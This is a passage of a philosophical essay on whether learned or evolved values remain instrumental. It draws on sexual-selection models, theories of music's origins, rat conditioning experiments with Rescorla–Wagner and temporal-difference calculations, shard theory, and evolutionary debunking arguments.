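The evidence from peacocks is mixed. Davis and Arnocky cite studies in which males with more eyespots on their trains mated more often and had larger offspring that survived better. But the train doesn't seem to slow the birds down, and its colours are inconspicuous to most of the mammals that hunt them, so it may not be much of a handicap. In another study, males with longer trains did better on one measure of immune function and worse on another.

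The psychologist Geoffrey Miller extended the idea to people in *The Mating Mind* (2000). He argued that art, music and wit evolved largely as courtship displays, which are hard to produce without an able and healthy brain. Some very old objects look like displays of skill. Stephen Davies's *The Artful Species* (2012) quotes a description of a prehistoric stone axe that curves around a fossil in the rock. The axe was the wrong size and shape for butchery, and its maker put far more work into it than any likely use required.

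Miller's account may explain why people admire difficult work, but it explains less well why they enjoy a sunset, which nobody made to impress them. Dutton proposed a similar theory of art. In *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds* (2013), the ornithologist Richard Prum objects that such theories explain little about why works of art take the forms they do.

### How a taste can spread without being useful

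Prum prefers an explanation closer to Darwin's. The British geneticist Ronald Fisher had worked out how it could operate:

1. For whatever reason, some females like slightly longer tails than others do, and they mate with longer-tailed males.
2. Their young tend to inherit both the father's long tail and the mother's liking for it, so the genes for the two become associated.
3. Long-tailed males get more mates. As their genes spread, so do the genes for liking long tails.
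4. With more females now choosing long tails, such tails are even more of an advantage.

The process stops when long-tailed males die young so often that their extra mates no longer make up for it.

In the early 1980s the biologists Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick turned this into mathematics. Let t be the average tail length, p the length that females prefer on average, and s the length that is best for survival. In a version of Lande's model, mate choice pulls tails towards p and early death pulls them back towards s. Tails stop changing when

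a(p − t) = b(t − s),

where a and b measure how strong the two pulls are.

Suppose survival and female preference pull equally strongly on tail length, and 20 cm is best for survival. If females prefer length p, tails settle at t = (p + 20)/2, which is 30 cm when females prefer 40 cm and 60 cm when they prefer 100 cm. On a graph of t against p, these resting points form a straight line, called a line of equilibria. Females in the model have the same number of young whichever male they choose, so selection never acts directly on the preference, and a population at 60 cm has no tendency to return to 20 cm. Chance can move it along the line in either direction. Two populations that start out alike may therefore end up with different tastes, neither better than the other.

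Suppose next that chance raises the preferred length from 40 to 42 cm, so that tails of 30 cm are now too short. As tails grow, the preference rises too, because the genes for tail length and preference are associated. If each extra centimetre of tail raises the preference by half a centimetre, tails settle at about 31.3 cm. If it raises the preference by 3 cm, the length at which they would settle moves up by 1.5 cm for each centimetre they grow, so they never reach it, a process known as Fisher's "runaway".

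A true runaway may be uncommon. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* put the genetic values that emerged from its simulations into Lande's equations. For one type of female preference, the equations didn't predict a runaway in any simulation. Choosing a mate also takes time and effort. Andrew Pomiankowski showed in 1987 that if choosing lowers females' survival or reproduction at all, the line of equilibria disappears in the simplest version of the model and tails return to the length that is best for survival.

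Prum nevertheless thinks biologists should treat the Lande–Kirkpatrick model as their null hypothesis, the explanation they accept until evidence rules it out. He argued this for a wide audience in *The Evolution of Beauty* (2017). According to a 2018 review of the book, he calls an ornament "arbitrary" if it has no connection with any measure of a mate's quality. His best evidence is that birds have evolved an enormous range of songs, dances and colours, whereas related species should have settled on similar ones if females were looking for signs of health. Prum also points out that songs are elaborate, unlike alarm calls. A bird judges a song before choosing the singer, but doesn't judge how well a neighbour warns of a hawk.

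The book was a finalist for a Pulitzer Prize, but the American Birding Association (2019) notes that reviewers in scientific journals were far more critical and found scientific and logical problems in it. One difficulty with treating the Lande–Kirkpatrick model as a null hypothesis is that a null hypothesis usually assumes no special conditions, whereas this model works only if inherited preferences do almost no harm to the animals that act on them. Failing to find a link between an ornament and health is also weak evidence that no link exists. The explanations can also be combined, as Davis and Arnocky point out. For example, runaway selection could produce a tail so extravagant that only healthy males can grow it.

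*Does Amount of Information Support Aesthetic Values?* describes an ornament that starts as a sign of health. As more females choose mates by it, the ornament may lose its connection with health, while females keep choosing it for its own sake.

Fisher's process works only on things that can change in response to being admired, such as peacocks and art. Prum suggests that Mozart's music changed what audiences wanted to hear, which in turn changed what other composers wrote. The night sky doesn't change because people admire it, so the pleasure it gives needs another explanation.

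### Pleasures that come from other abilities

Female guppies, small freshwater fish, tend to prefer males with orange spots. Helen Rodd and colleagues (2002), in *A Possible Non-Sexual Origin of Mate Preference*, found that guppies of both sexes also peck at orange objects, and that females preferred orange males more strongly in populations that were more attracted to orange objects. Orange fruit sometimes falls into their streams and is good to eat. Females may therefore have liked orange before any male had orange spots, and males may have evolved the spots to exploit that liking. Biologists call such a pre-existing liking a sensory bias.

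Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, proposed that we find things beautiful when our minds can take them in easily. This would explain the appeal of symmetry and clear contrast. In one of their earlier experiments, people liked the same picture of an object more if a matching outline had flashed up just before it, too briefly for them to notice. The outline helped them recognize the object faster. Ease can't be the whole explanation, because people find cathedrals more beautiful than blank walls, which are easier to take in. But if ease is part of the explanation, people could find a pattern beautiful even though liking that pattern never helped anyone.

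Steven Pinker made the best-known argument of this kind in *How the Mind Works* (1997), where he called music "auditory cheesecake". People evolved a taste for sugar and fat, not for cheesecake, which bakers later made by combining the two. Pinker thinks music similarly stimulates abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech, picking out one sound among many and hearing emotion in a cry. Biologists call a trait like this a by-product, or a "spandrel".

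### What was music for?

Music is a good test of Pinker's view because people make it in nearly every society and spend a great deal of time on it. Darwin thought it began as courtship. But Chittar and colleagues point out in *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts* that courtship doesn't explain why people sing at work and at funerals, or why children sing. In 2021 two groups of researchers published rival theories of its origin side by side.

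Patrick Savage and colleagues, in *Music as a Coevolved System for Social Bonding*, argue that music evolved because it brings people closer. Monkeys bond by grooming one partner at a time, whereas a whole camp can sing together. Savage and colleagues cite experiments in which people come to like each other more when they move in time together, and evidence that music affects brain systems for reward and attachment. They think culture and genes influenced each other, with groups inventing ways of making music that gave an advantage to people who were good at joining in.

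Samuel Mehr and colleagues argue in *Origins of Music in Credible Signaling* that the need to feel close to others leaves open why music evolved, since selection could have met that need without hours of singing. They think music evolved to convey information that is hard to fake. Fifty people can't dance and sing in close time unless they have practised together, so a performance shows visitors how many allies a group has and how well they coordinate. They compare this with the calls that many animals use to defend territory. Singing to a baby shows that it has the singer's attention, since it is hard to sing to one person while attending to another. In a related experiment, babies in the United States relaxed more to foreign lullabies than to other foreign songs.

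Other findings support parts of both theories. *The origins and function of musical performance*, by the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar, reviews a series of experiments in which making music activated the brain's endorphin system, the same system that underlies bonding through grooming in primates. People felt closer to those they made music with, but not to close friends who were absent. Music didn't directly make them more generous or cooperative. Dunbar thinks cooperation comes later, once people have made music together often enough to form real relationships.

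Chittar and colleagues followed five BaYaka women in the Republic of Congo on trips to gather food. The women were more likely to sing in large groups, especially among people they knew less well. Mehr's theory predicts this, but so does Savage's, since people have more bonding to do with those they hardly know. In *Love songs and serenades*, Bamford and colleagues suggest that signalling to outsiders may be best seen as part of social bonding. Courtship may also play a role, since *Simultaneous Cooperation and Competition in the Evolution of Musical Behavior* found signs that choir singers compete for attention from the opposite sex even while they blend their voices.

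A finding from Paraguay makes both theories harder to defend. Manvir Singh and Kim Hill (2025) report in *Loss of Dance and Infant-Directed Song Among the Northern Aché* that Hill, in about ten years of fieldwork, never saw the Northern Aché dance or heard them sing to their babies. Aché parents still soothe their babies, so any inborn readiness to sing lullabies isn't enough to produce them without a tradition to learn from.

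Most of this research shows that music is useful, which Pinker could accept. Davis and Arnocky warn that a trait's usefulness isn't enough to show that selection shaped it for that use. Birthday cake brings families together, but nobody thinks we evolved a special liking for it. Rowing in time also seems to release endorphins, so the bonding may come from shared effort rather than from melody. Babies' response to foreign lullabies is harder for Pinker to explain, though they might be reacting to the same soft, slow sounds that make a speaking voice soothing. Different parts of music could also have different origins. Podlipniak (2025), in *The role of musical pitch in long‐distance defensive signaling*, mentions proposals that rhythm came from synchronized signals for scaring off enemies, while musical pitch was a by-product.

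### What a filter by origin would keep

Suppose Pinker is right that the love of music served no evolutionary function, and Tooby and Cosmides are right that friendship evolved because our ancestors needed help in a crisis. A filter by origin that goes by evolutionary history would then keep the love of music but discard friendship, along with curiosity, which helped our ancestors learn. Someone whose values were filtered this way might still love music for its own sake but care about a friend's survival only as a means to something else.

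If Savage is right instead, we would have to give up our love of music because it brought people together. Whether someone may keep singing for its own sake would then depend on what singing did for people who died tens of thousands of years ago.

A supporter of the filter could try to avoid this by discarding by-products too, but that would leave no desires, because every human desire depends on a brain that selection shaped. On Pinker's account, for example, the pleasure of music comes from abilities that selection favoured because they were useful, just as a guppy's taste for orange mates may come from its taste for fruit.

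Runaway tastes are hard to classify in either version. While tails are getting longer, a female who likes long tails has sons who attract more mates, so her taste helps spread her genes. Once the population reaches the line of equilibria, her sons' extra mates only make up for their earlier deaths, and the taste no longer gives her an advantage. A filter would need a rule for whether a liking that was useful for a hundred generations and useless for the next ten thousand "arose because it served something else".

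Strange results don't refute the filter. Its supporters never claimed that it would keep what people cherish most, and they can say that an accidental taste passes because there is no earlier end from which its worth could have come.

However, this reply weakens the case for discarding friendship. That case treated a former means as only a means because its worth came from the end it served. An accidental taste never served such an end, so if it is worth keeping, that must be because someone wants its object for its own sake. People want their friends' well-being for its own sake too. The supporter would have to explain why having once been useful makes a desire worse than one that never was.

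Whether the filter keeps the pleasure people take in a green valley also depends on the evidence. The filter discards that pleasure if Orians and Heerwagen are right, but keeps it if it is only a side effect of how easily we take in certain shapes. Yet people who would refuse Soares's offer to replace their enjoyment of scenery with a better way of finding good land are unlikely to need more data from Brazil to decide.

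## When does learning turn a means into an end?

Learning is easier to study than the evolution of human tastes, because it happens within a lifetime and experimenters can control which events an animal experiences together. Learning may explain why a small child loves the mother who feeds them, or why a woman who took up Italian for a posting to Milan keeps reading it after her employer cancels the move. But people may keep pursuing something they first wanted as a means out of habit, or because they still hope it will be useful, without wanting it for its own sake.

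### Misers, sailors and reluctant mothers

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that money had become an end for many people. In *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he writes that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People first want it for what it buys, but some associate it so strongly with those things that they come to want it for itself. Mill thought people could come to love virtue in the same way. He also held that people desire only happiness, by which he meant pleasure. G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, thought this contradicted Mill's admission that people desire money for itself. Mill had tried to avoid the contradiction by describing money and virtue as parts of a person's happiness.

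In 1886 the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt named a broader phenomenon "heterogony of ends", in which pursuing one purpose leads to experiences that create new purposes. For example, someone goes to an exhibition to spend an evening with a friend, sees a painting there and wants to buy it. The painting was never a means to the friend's company, so a purpose acquired while pursuing another doesn't always begin as a means to it.

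Allport's paper on functional autonomy describes motives that outlast their original purpose. A sailor first goes to sea to earn a living, and years later, as a wealthy banker, still longs for the sea. A young mother doesn't want her baby and looks after it only because she fears the law and the neighbours. Caring for the child gradually makes her love it, and she stands by it even when it grows up to be a criminal and she loses money and peace of mind as a result. Allport compares such motives to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer gets any nourishment from it.

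The psychologist William McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of this idea. If practice turns means into ends, the skills we practise most should become our strongest desires, yet few people have a strong desire to get dressed. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still perfecting it. A learner is eager to drive, while an experienced driver just wants to get somewhere. Art, science and love can last as motives because nobody finishes perfecting them. Allport's reply doesn't explain the miser very well, since hoarding coins takes little skill.

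Some of Allport's evidence also has little to do with wanting. He mentions rats that were still scratching their ears a month after an experimenter had irritated the skin, although it had healed, and rats that kept taking a long route to food after they had learned a shorter one. Someone who absent-mindedly drives to the office on a Saturday does so out of habit, not because they value being there. An experiment can show that a means has become an end only if it rules out habit as well as the hope of a reward.

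### Working for a light

Suppose a hungry rat repeatedly sees a light just before it gets food. An experimenter then gives it a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food, and the rat presses the lever again and again. Psychologists call the light a conditioned reinforcer. The rat may want the light for its own sake, but it may also be pressing because it expects food to follow.

The devaluation test can help decide between these explanations. The experimenter makes the original goal undesirable, then checks whether the animal still wants the thing that used to lead to it. If the goal is food, a rat can learn that the food makes it sick, which serves the same purpose as the bad news Yudkowsky's shopper heard on the radio.

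Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes an experiment that Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) reported in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats later got a lever that produced only the cue, they still pressed it.

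Burke, Franz and colleagues did a similar experiment in 2007, in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*. They taught rats that a cue came before flavoured sugar pellets. They then injected one group with lithium chloride right after it ate the pellets, until those rats refused the pellets. The other group had its pellets and injections on different days and kept eating. The researchers then removed the food cup and gave the rats a lever and a chain, one of which produced the cue and the other a control signal.

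The rats worked more for the cue than for the control signal, and the researchers found no sign that spoiling the pellets made a difference. Eleven rats are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but twelve healthy rats in another of their experiments behaved the same way.

This experiment is more convincing than Allport's examples partly because pressing the lever or pulling the chain had never produced food, so the rats couldn't have been repeating an old habit of working for food. Habit can confound simpler experiments. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* describes one in which rats pressed a lever for food until they had earned either 120 or 360 rewards, and the researchers then fed some of them until they were full. Rats with moderate training pressed less once they were full, but being full makes much less difference after long training, which is why psychologists call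 the behavior a habit.

Second, the rats had stopped eating the pellets, so they clearly no longer wanted them. In a 1992 experiment that Rigoli describes, rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry pressed it just as often when they were full. They did this because they had never eaten this food on a full stomach and hadn't learned that it would be less appealing, not because they had come to value pressing. When the lever delivered food again, they soon stopped pressing.

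A cue can also be a mere means. Burke and colleagues taught five rats that a light meant pellets of one flavour, then turned on a sound together with the light and delivered pellets of another flavour that the rats liked equally well. The rats already expected something just as good from the light, so they could learn only the flavour from the sound. They worked for the sound as well. In a related study from the same laboratory, however, rats stopped working for a cue of this kind once the researchers spoiled the food. An ordinary cue probably appeals to a rat both in itself and as a means to food.

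### How a value can outlast its source

An equation that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 shows how this could happen. Let V be the value an animal has learned to give the light, R the reward that follows the light on a particular trial, and α the speed of learning, a number between 0 and 1. After each trial,

new V = V + α(R − V).

The animal learns from the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. Suppose that the food is worth 10, that α is 0.3 and that the light starts out worthless:

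| Trial | Value of the light before | Surprise (R − V) | Value of the light after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 |

Now the experimenter makes the food sickening, without turning on the light. The food may be worth −5 to the rat from then on, but the equation changes V only on trials in which the light appears. The light is therefore still worth 7.6 when the rat first gets the lever. A rat that recalculated the light's value from the food's current value would not press the lever.

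But the light gradually loses its value if it keeps appearing without food. R is 0 each time, so V falls from 7.6 to 5.3, then 3.7, then 2.6. Psychologists call this extinction. A rat can go on wanting the light for a while after the food has lost its appeal, but according to the equation the wanting will fade.

### A tone that outlasted the light

Rigoli describes an experiment by Rescorla (1980) in which animals first learned that a light came before food. Then they heard a tone before the light, without getting any food, and began to respond to the tone too. After the experimenter spoiled the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone.

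The animals had learned to expect food after the light, so they stopped responding to it when they no longer wanted the food. They kept responding to the tone, even though it owed its value to the light, because food had never followed the tone. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* (Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that an animal links the tone to the state that food puts it in, rather than to the food.

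This may be compatible with the experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, in which spoiling the food didn't stop rats from working for a cue that had come directly before it. Rigoli's explanation is that the animals value such a cue both as a means to food and for itself. The experiments also measured different behaviour, as Rescorla recorded the animals' responses to signals, while Parkinson and colleagues recorded whether rats would work to produce one.

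The Rescorla–Wagner equation can't explain how the tone acquired any value, because food never followed it. With R = 0 and V = 0, nothing changes. *SSCC TD*, a paper on computer models of learning, points out that a method called temporal-difference learning can explain it. This method counts the value of the next signal as well as any reward:

new V = V + α(R + V of the next signal − V).

With the light starting at 7.6 and α still 0.3, the values change like this:

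| Pairings of tone and light | Value of the tone | Value of the light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The tone gains value from the light, which loses value because no food follows it. After three pairings the tone is worth more than the light, but from the fourth pairing on, the tone loses value too. Similarly, Gostolupce and colleagues report that in real experiments animals respond less to the second signal as the number of pairings increases, and may even learn that it means no food is coming.

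They also report that the second signal often keeps its effect when experimenters extinguish the first. In some experiments, rats learn to fear a light that comes before a shock, and then a tone that comes before the light. After seeing the light many times without a shock, they stop fearing it but still fear the tone. But if the two signals appear at the same moment, or are very similar, such as two coloured lights, extinguishing the first weakens the effect of the second as well.

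If human values work similarly, those furthest from an innate reward may depend on it least. But nobody has yet spoiled the food and then tested whether animals will work for the second signal, as Parkinson and colleagues did with the first.

### What people might learn to want

Rigoli uses this research to argue that learning changes people's ends as well as their beliefs. In Yudkowsky's formula for expected utility, P represents beliefs and U represents ends. U corresponds roughly to what Rigoli calls the reward function.

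Rats still work for the light after they stop wanting the food it signals, so Rigoli concludes that the light has acquired a positive value of its own in the reward function. If they wanted the light only as a sign of food, they would have learned only a new probability. Some theorists would say that, by definition, a reward function can't include such stored values. Rigoli replies that this definition would rule out learned ends before anyone had looked at the evidence.

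Rigoli suggests that learned ends save effort, rather like the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave its pieces. If money leads to good things in most situations, a person who wants money for its own sake doesn't have to work out each time what it will lead to. Rigoli distinguishes these learned ends from subgoals, which are instrumental values, such as wanting to run a business only to get rich.

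The American psychologist B. F. Skinner thought money was especially powerful because people associate it with so many different rewards. That would help explain Mill's miser. But experiments have given Skinner's idea only modest support, and Rigoli's suggestion that money matters more to people who have used it in many different settings also needs testing.

### Copying other people's ends

Rigoli's second source of new ends is imitation. In a 1961 experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely than other children to attack it later, even though nobody had rewarded the adult. They could have been copying movements automatically, or trying to get on with the adult. Or, as Rigoli suggests, they may have inferred that the adult wanted to damage the doll and adopted this aim themselves.

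Rigoli finds the best evidence in an experiment by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek (2008) with children aged three to five. At first, getting a small plastic disc for a correct answer didn't improve the children's performance. It did after they saw other children receive discs, though they couldn't see what those children were doing to earn them. Rigoli concludes that the discs had become an end, since the children had never exchanged them for anything. But a child who sees others collecting discs could reasonably guess that they are useful, and would then want them as a means.

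If people do copy ends, some learned values were never means for the person who holds them. A man might save string during a war because he can't buy any. His daughter picks up the habit of wasting nothing, and fifty years later she still dislikes throwing string away, with no further reason for keeping it. Saving string was a means for her father, but never for her. A filter by origin would need a rule about whether one person's original reason counts against another person's value.

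The values people care about most, such as generosity and respect for tradition, are harder to study than discs or lights because nobody can see them. Rigoli speculates that someone might learn, through approval, to like attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents. Their brain might then pick out what these have in common, and they would begin to value tradition in new situations. Researchers haven't tested whether people acquire abstract values this way. Nobody has even run the devaluation test on children who learn to like a signal by watching others get rewards after it.

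### Why don't learned values fade?

According to the equation, a learned value declines when the reward stops coming. Allport's sailor is a less serious exception than he appears. He now works in a bank and no longer goes to sea, so he has no new trials in which wages fail to follow, and the equation predicts no change. The woman who reads Italian novels every evening is a harder case, because each evening is another trial in which reading does not lead to Milan.

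Steven Byrnes would look for rewards she is still getting. In *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he defines a desire as a concept that was active in the mind just before a reward, so that it now seems good as an end in itself. He thinks people soon unlearn a desire that no longer predicts any reward. On this view, the woman's desire to read Italian began with Milan, but it persists because the novels satisfy her curiosity or because her friends admire her for reading them.

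Allport thought that mature motives keep themselves going, so he and Byrnes disagree about what would happen if every such reward disappeared. The rat experiments can't settle this, because they last days rather than decades. Rigoli points out that extinction may hide a learned response rather than erase it. An animal that has stopped responding to a signal in one cage may start again in a different cage, or after some time. It is unknown whether this is also true of learned ends. There is more evidence that people acquire most of their ethical values when young and largely keep them as adults.

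An earlier computer simulation, in *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024), showed another way for a value to last. It placed a learner on a grid of 25 squares. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and a "caregiver" program gave the learner a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. After 6,000 rounds, the program stopped giving rewards. An ordinary learner soon stopped going to the green square, since each step still carried a penalty and reaching the square no longer earned a reward.

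A second learner had trained a separate network to predict the caregiver's rewards. Once the caregiver had gone, this network's predictions served as the reward, and the learner kept reaching the square as reliably as one whose caregiver had stayed. The value lasted because the absence of praise never corrected the predictions. But when the researchers trained the network on only a twelfth of the data, the learner reached the square less often while its internal reward kept rising. In one case it went round in loops. A child who learns from too little praise might similarly end up wanting something its parents never meant to encourage.

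The simulation shows that this mechanism can work, but not that people have it. Two later accounts offer other explanations of how people can keep a value when nobody is there to reward them. Byrnes (2025) thinks that just imagining approval can trigger an innate reward, so a person doesn't need an internal copy of the caregiver's judgments. Rigoli (2026) adds that someone may have adopted the caregiver's aim by watching them, without being praised.

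### Rewards that already concern other people

Byrnes thinks humans have many more innate rewards than things like food and warmth. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into a part that learns during life and a part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains the innate drives. He believes some of these drives underlie friendship, love and the sense of fairness. The story of the child who loves its mother because milk follows her arrival assumes that innate rewards are only things like food and warmth. If that were true, no friendship could come from an innate social drive.

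He describes two of these rewards in the most detail. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant when a friend seems happy and unpleasant when they seem to be suffering. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant when people we like or admire think well of us. Neither requires the other person to be present. For example, someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased just from thinking about it.

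Byrnes explains this with the example of spiders. Genes can build a brain that reacts to the sight of a large spider, but not one that directly detects an unseen spider. If only the sight were unpleasant, a person could solve the problem by shutting their eyes. So it helps if the unpleasantness extends to the thought of a spider nearby. In the same way, bad news about a friend in another country can hurt as much as seeing the friend in pain.

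If Byrnes is right, a learned value need not have begun as an instrumental one. A girl learns to want her friend Maya to be happy because Maya's happiness has itself been rewarding, not because it used to bring her food or favours. Learning has only directed an innate concern toward a particular person, much as it can direct a taste for sugar toward a particular chocolate bar.

The brain circuits in Byrnes's account are still partly hypothetical. Rigoli cites independent evidence that very young children in every culture studied seek closeness to other people and help them without being asked. This evidence is consistent with innate social rewards, but doesn't show that they work as Byrnes describes.

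### The cause of a desire and its object

The cause of a desire can be different from its object, so even if Sympathy Reward caused the girl to want Maya to be happy, it doesn't follow that she wants this as a means to the reward. Suppose Anna and Ben both began reading a lot because their parents praised them for it. Anna still reads to be praised, but Ben now wants to know how the story ends. Praise helped cause Ben's desire, but it isn't what he wants. If their parents announced that they would never praise reading again, Ben would still have a reason to finish his book, but Anna wouldn't.

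Ben's desire may still depend on rewards in his brain. If stories stopped giving him pleasure, he might gradually lose interest. But then further experience would have changed what he wants. Anna, by contrast, can put down her book as soon as she hears the news, without any change in what she wants. A desire can need a continuing cause and still be for its object's own sake, so even if Byrnes is right that unrewarded desires fade, this doesn't make them instrumental.

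Sympathy can look more selfish than this suggests. Byrnes notes that a friend's suffering is unpleasant to witness, so people can feel better by looking away or by persuading themselves that the friend is fine. Someone who wanted only to stop feeling bad would be as satisfied with either of these as with helping, and people do sometimes look away. But suppose a man hears that his sick friend has recovered, feels relieved, and then learns that the report was false. He wouldn't think that he'd had what he wanted until he learned the truth. He wanted his friend to recover, and he felt relieved because he believed that this had happened.

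Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, depends on the same difference. When a baby tastes juice, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements just led to the juice. Repetition builds this into a "shard", a tendency to seek juice, rather than reward, in similar situations. On this theory, a person's values are a collection of shards, and different ones are active at different times.

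Peter McCluskey (2023), in *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values*, cites shard theory in support of a claim close to the third step of the emptying argument. He concludes that most human values are better explained as subgoals than as terminal values, and that this applies to virtually every value that humans don't share with other species. He gives these reasons:

- People credit themselves with many noble motives, but simple selfishness often explains their behaviour better.
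- Wanting wealth, prestige, safety or health can largely be explained as wanting more power over one's own life.
- Shard theory implies that most human values depend on context.

The first is a good reason to doubt what people say about themselves. A man who gives to charity only when others are watching probably wants their approval more than he wants to help. But this would show that he had named the wrong end, and approval might still be a terminal value for him. The second may be true of many people who want money, and we can find out by asking whether they would still want it if it gave them no power, as Mill's miser apparently would.

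Dependence on context is weaker evidence that a value is instrumental. Hunger comes and goes, and a father may not think about his daughter during a meeting, but neither fact makes food or the daughter a means to something else. Comparison with other species doesn't settle the matter either, because people may share most of their innate rewards with other animals and still learn ends that no other animal has. If even a rat can come to want a light after it has stopped wanting the food, a new end need not be only a subgoal.

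McCluskey accepts that human values don't fall neatly into two groups. His example is sex, which has an evolutionary function but which people often treat as an end. He wonders whether it is really terminal or depends on certain hormones and sense organs. It could be both. A drug that blocked those hormones might take away a man's desire for sex without changing his beliefs about what sex leads to. By contrast, when the shopper put back the car keys, only a belief about chocolate had changed.

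## Does knowing a value's evolutionary origin give a reason to give it up?

Suppose Tooby and Cosmides are right that people care about their friends because devoted friends kept our ancestors alive through injuries such as a broken leg. A woman who learns this still cares about her friends for their own sake. But it may bother her that she would apparently have thought her friends mattered even if they didn't.

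This unease can be made into a debunking argument, according to which a belief or attitude loses its justification because of what caused it. The argument doesn't require that a desire which began as a means is only a means, so it could justify removing evolved values in a reflection procedure even if the emptying argument fails.

### When a cause counts against a belief

According to one medical theory, Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had an agonising skin disease that causes self-loathing. The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, thinks it would be absurd to reject Marx's claims for this reason. Marx gave arguments, and they are good or bad whatever prompted him to write them. But if someone chose a belief by flipping a coin, finding this out should shake the belief, because the way a coin lands has no connection with the truth. Kahane calls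 such a process "off track". The general form of a debunking argument is then:

1. Causal premise: X explains why a person believes p.
2. Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
3. So the person's belief in p is unjustified.

A little probability theory shows how this works. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, so you give it a probability of 0.5. A friend who is right 95% of the time tells you that it is true. The probability rises to

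(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

Then you find out that this friend says yes to everything. You would have heard "yes" whether the true answer was yes or no, so 0.95 and 0.05 both become 1, and the probability goes back to 0.5, not to 0. Debunking removes the support for a belief, but it can't show that the belief is false.

An off-track cause also undermines a belief only if it fully explains why the person holds it. With more musical talent, Einstein might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. And a person who came to a belief for a silly reason may have found good reasons since. Kahane therefore thinks debunking matters most where people have run out of reasons and can only say that something seems right to them. Beliefs about what is good in itself are usually like this, and most people can't say why pain is bad, for example.

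In an evolutionary debunking argument, X is our evolutionary history and p is a claim about value. Kahane points out that the debunker needn't know which evolutionary story is true, as long as one of them is. The story doesn't have to be about usefulness. If a taste spread by accident, its history is more like a coin toss, which is an even worse basis for a belief about value. So a filter by origin would keep the love of music if Pinker is right that it is a by-product, but a debunker who thinks music has objective value could attack the belief in that value whether or not Pinker is right.

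### A pill for believing things about Napoleon

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. You have always believed that he lost, and then you discover that someone once slipped you the pill. Joyce thinks you should stop trusting your belief until you find independent evidence, even though Napoleon did lose.

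Joyce thinks natural selection has done much the same with our moral beliefs. Biologists explain how the moral sense evolved in terms of cooperation, reputation and kin, without needing to assume that anything was really right or wrong when our ancestors were alive. Joyce concludes that we have no grounds for our moral beliefs or for their opposites. But as Kahane explains, Joyce thinks we may have practical reasons to carry on with morality as a useful fiction.

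Someone who has taken the Waterloo pill can check their belief about the battle in a history book. It is less clear how to check the belief that kindness is good, because any judgement we consult about what matters may have the same sort of origin. Sinclair (2018), in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, argues that Joyce's case against moral knowledge therefore depends on what we may assume about moral truth while assessing that case. Sinclair thinks we can reasonably assume enough to give at least a partial account of how we know right from wrong, and that the debunker has to show why we shouldn't.

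### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street published a related argument in the same year, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), but she was arguing against realism about value. A realist, in her sense, thinks that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including the ones we would have after reflection. By evaluative attitudes she means desires and feelings of approval as well as considered judgements.

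She starts from the premise that selection has had an enormous influence on these attitudes. Nearly everywhere, people think that they have a reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. They could in principle have thought that a favour is a reason to harm whoever did it, but creatures that felt this way would have left few descendants.

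Street thinks selection shaped older and simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help a chimpanzee that has groomed it. In her view, our judgements developed on top of these tendencies and weren't inherited fully formed. If we had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs fathered by other males, our considered views about infanticide would probably be different. Street admits that the details are speculative and presents her argument as conditional on their being roughly right.

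A realist now has to say whether the pressures of selection had any relation to the independent truths about value.

Suppose evolution shaped our values without any relation to which values are true. Street argues that most of our value judgements would then probably be wrong. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer, since the boat would arrive only by luck. A realist could object that people also reflect on their values and can correct them. Street answers that we can assess a value only by using other values, so if evolution has distorted them all, reflection relies on distorted values too.

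Another possibility is that selection favoured people who could recognise truths about value. Derek Parfit suggested to Street that selection may have favoured our ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured speed in cheetahs. She calls this the tracking account and points out that, as a scientific hypothesis, it has to compete with others. She proposes the "adaptive link" account instead. Ancestors who felt that they should look after their children did look after them, and so had more surviving children. It doesn't help the explanation to add that they really should have done so.

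The tracking account has particular trouble with values we have come to reject. People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Street can explain this, since favouring one's own group directed help to relatives and to people likely to return it. A realist who thinks the prejudice is wrong can't say that it evolved because it was true. However, Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail.

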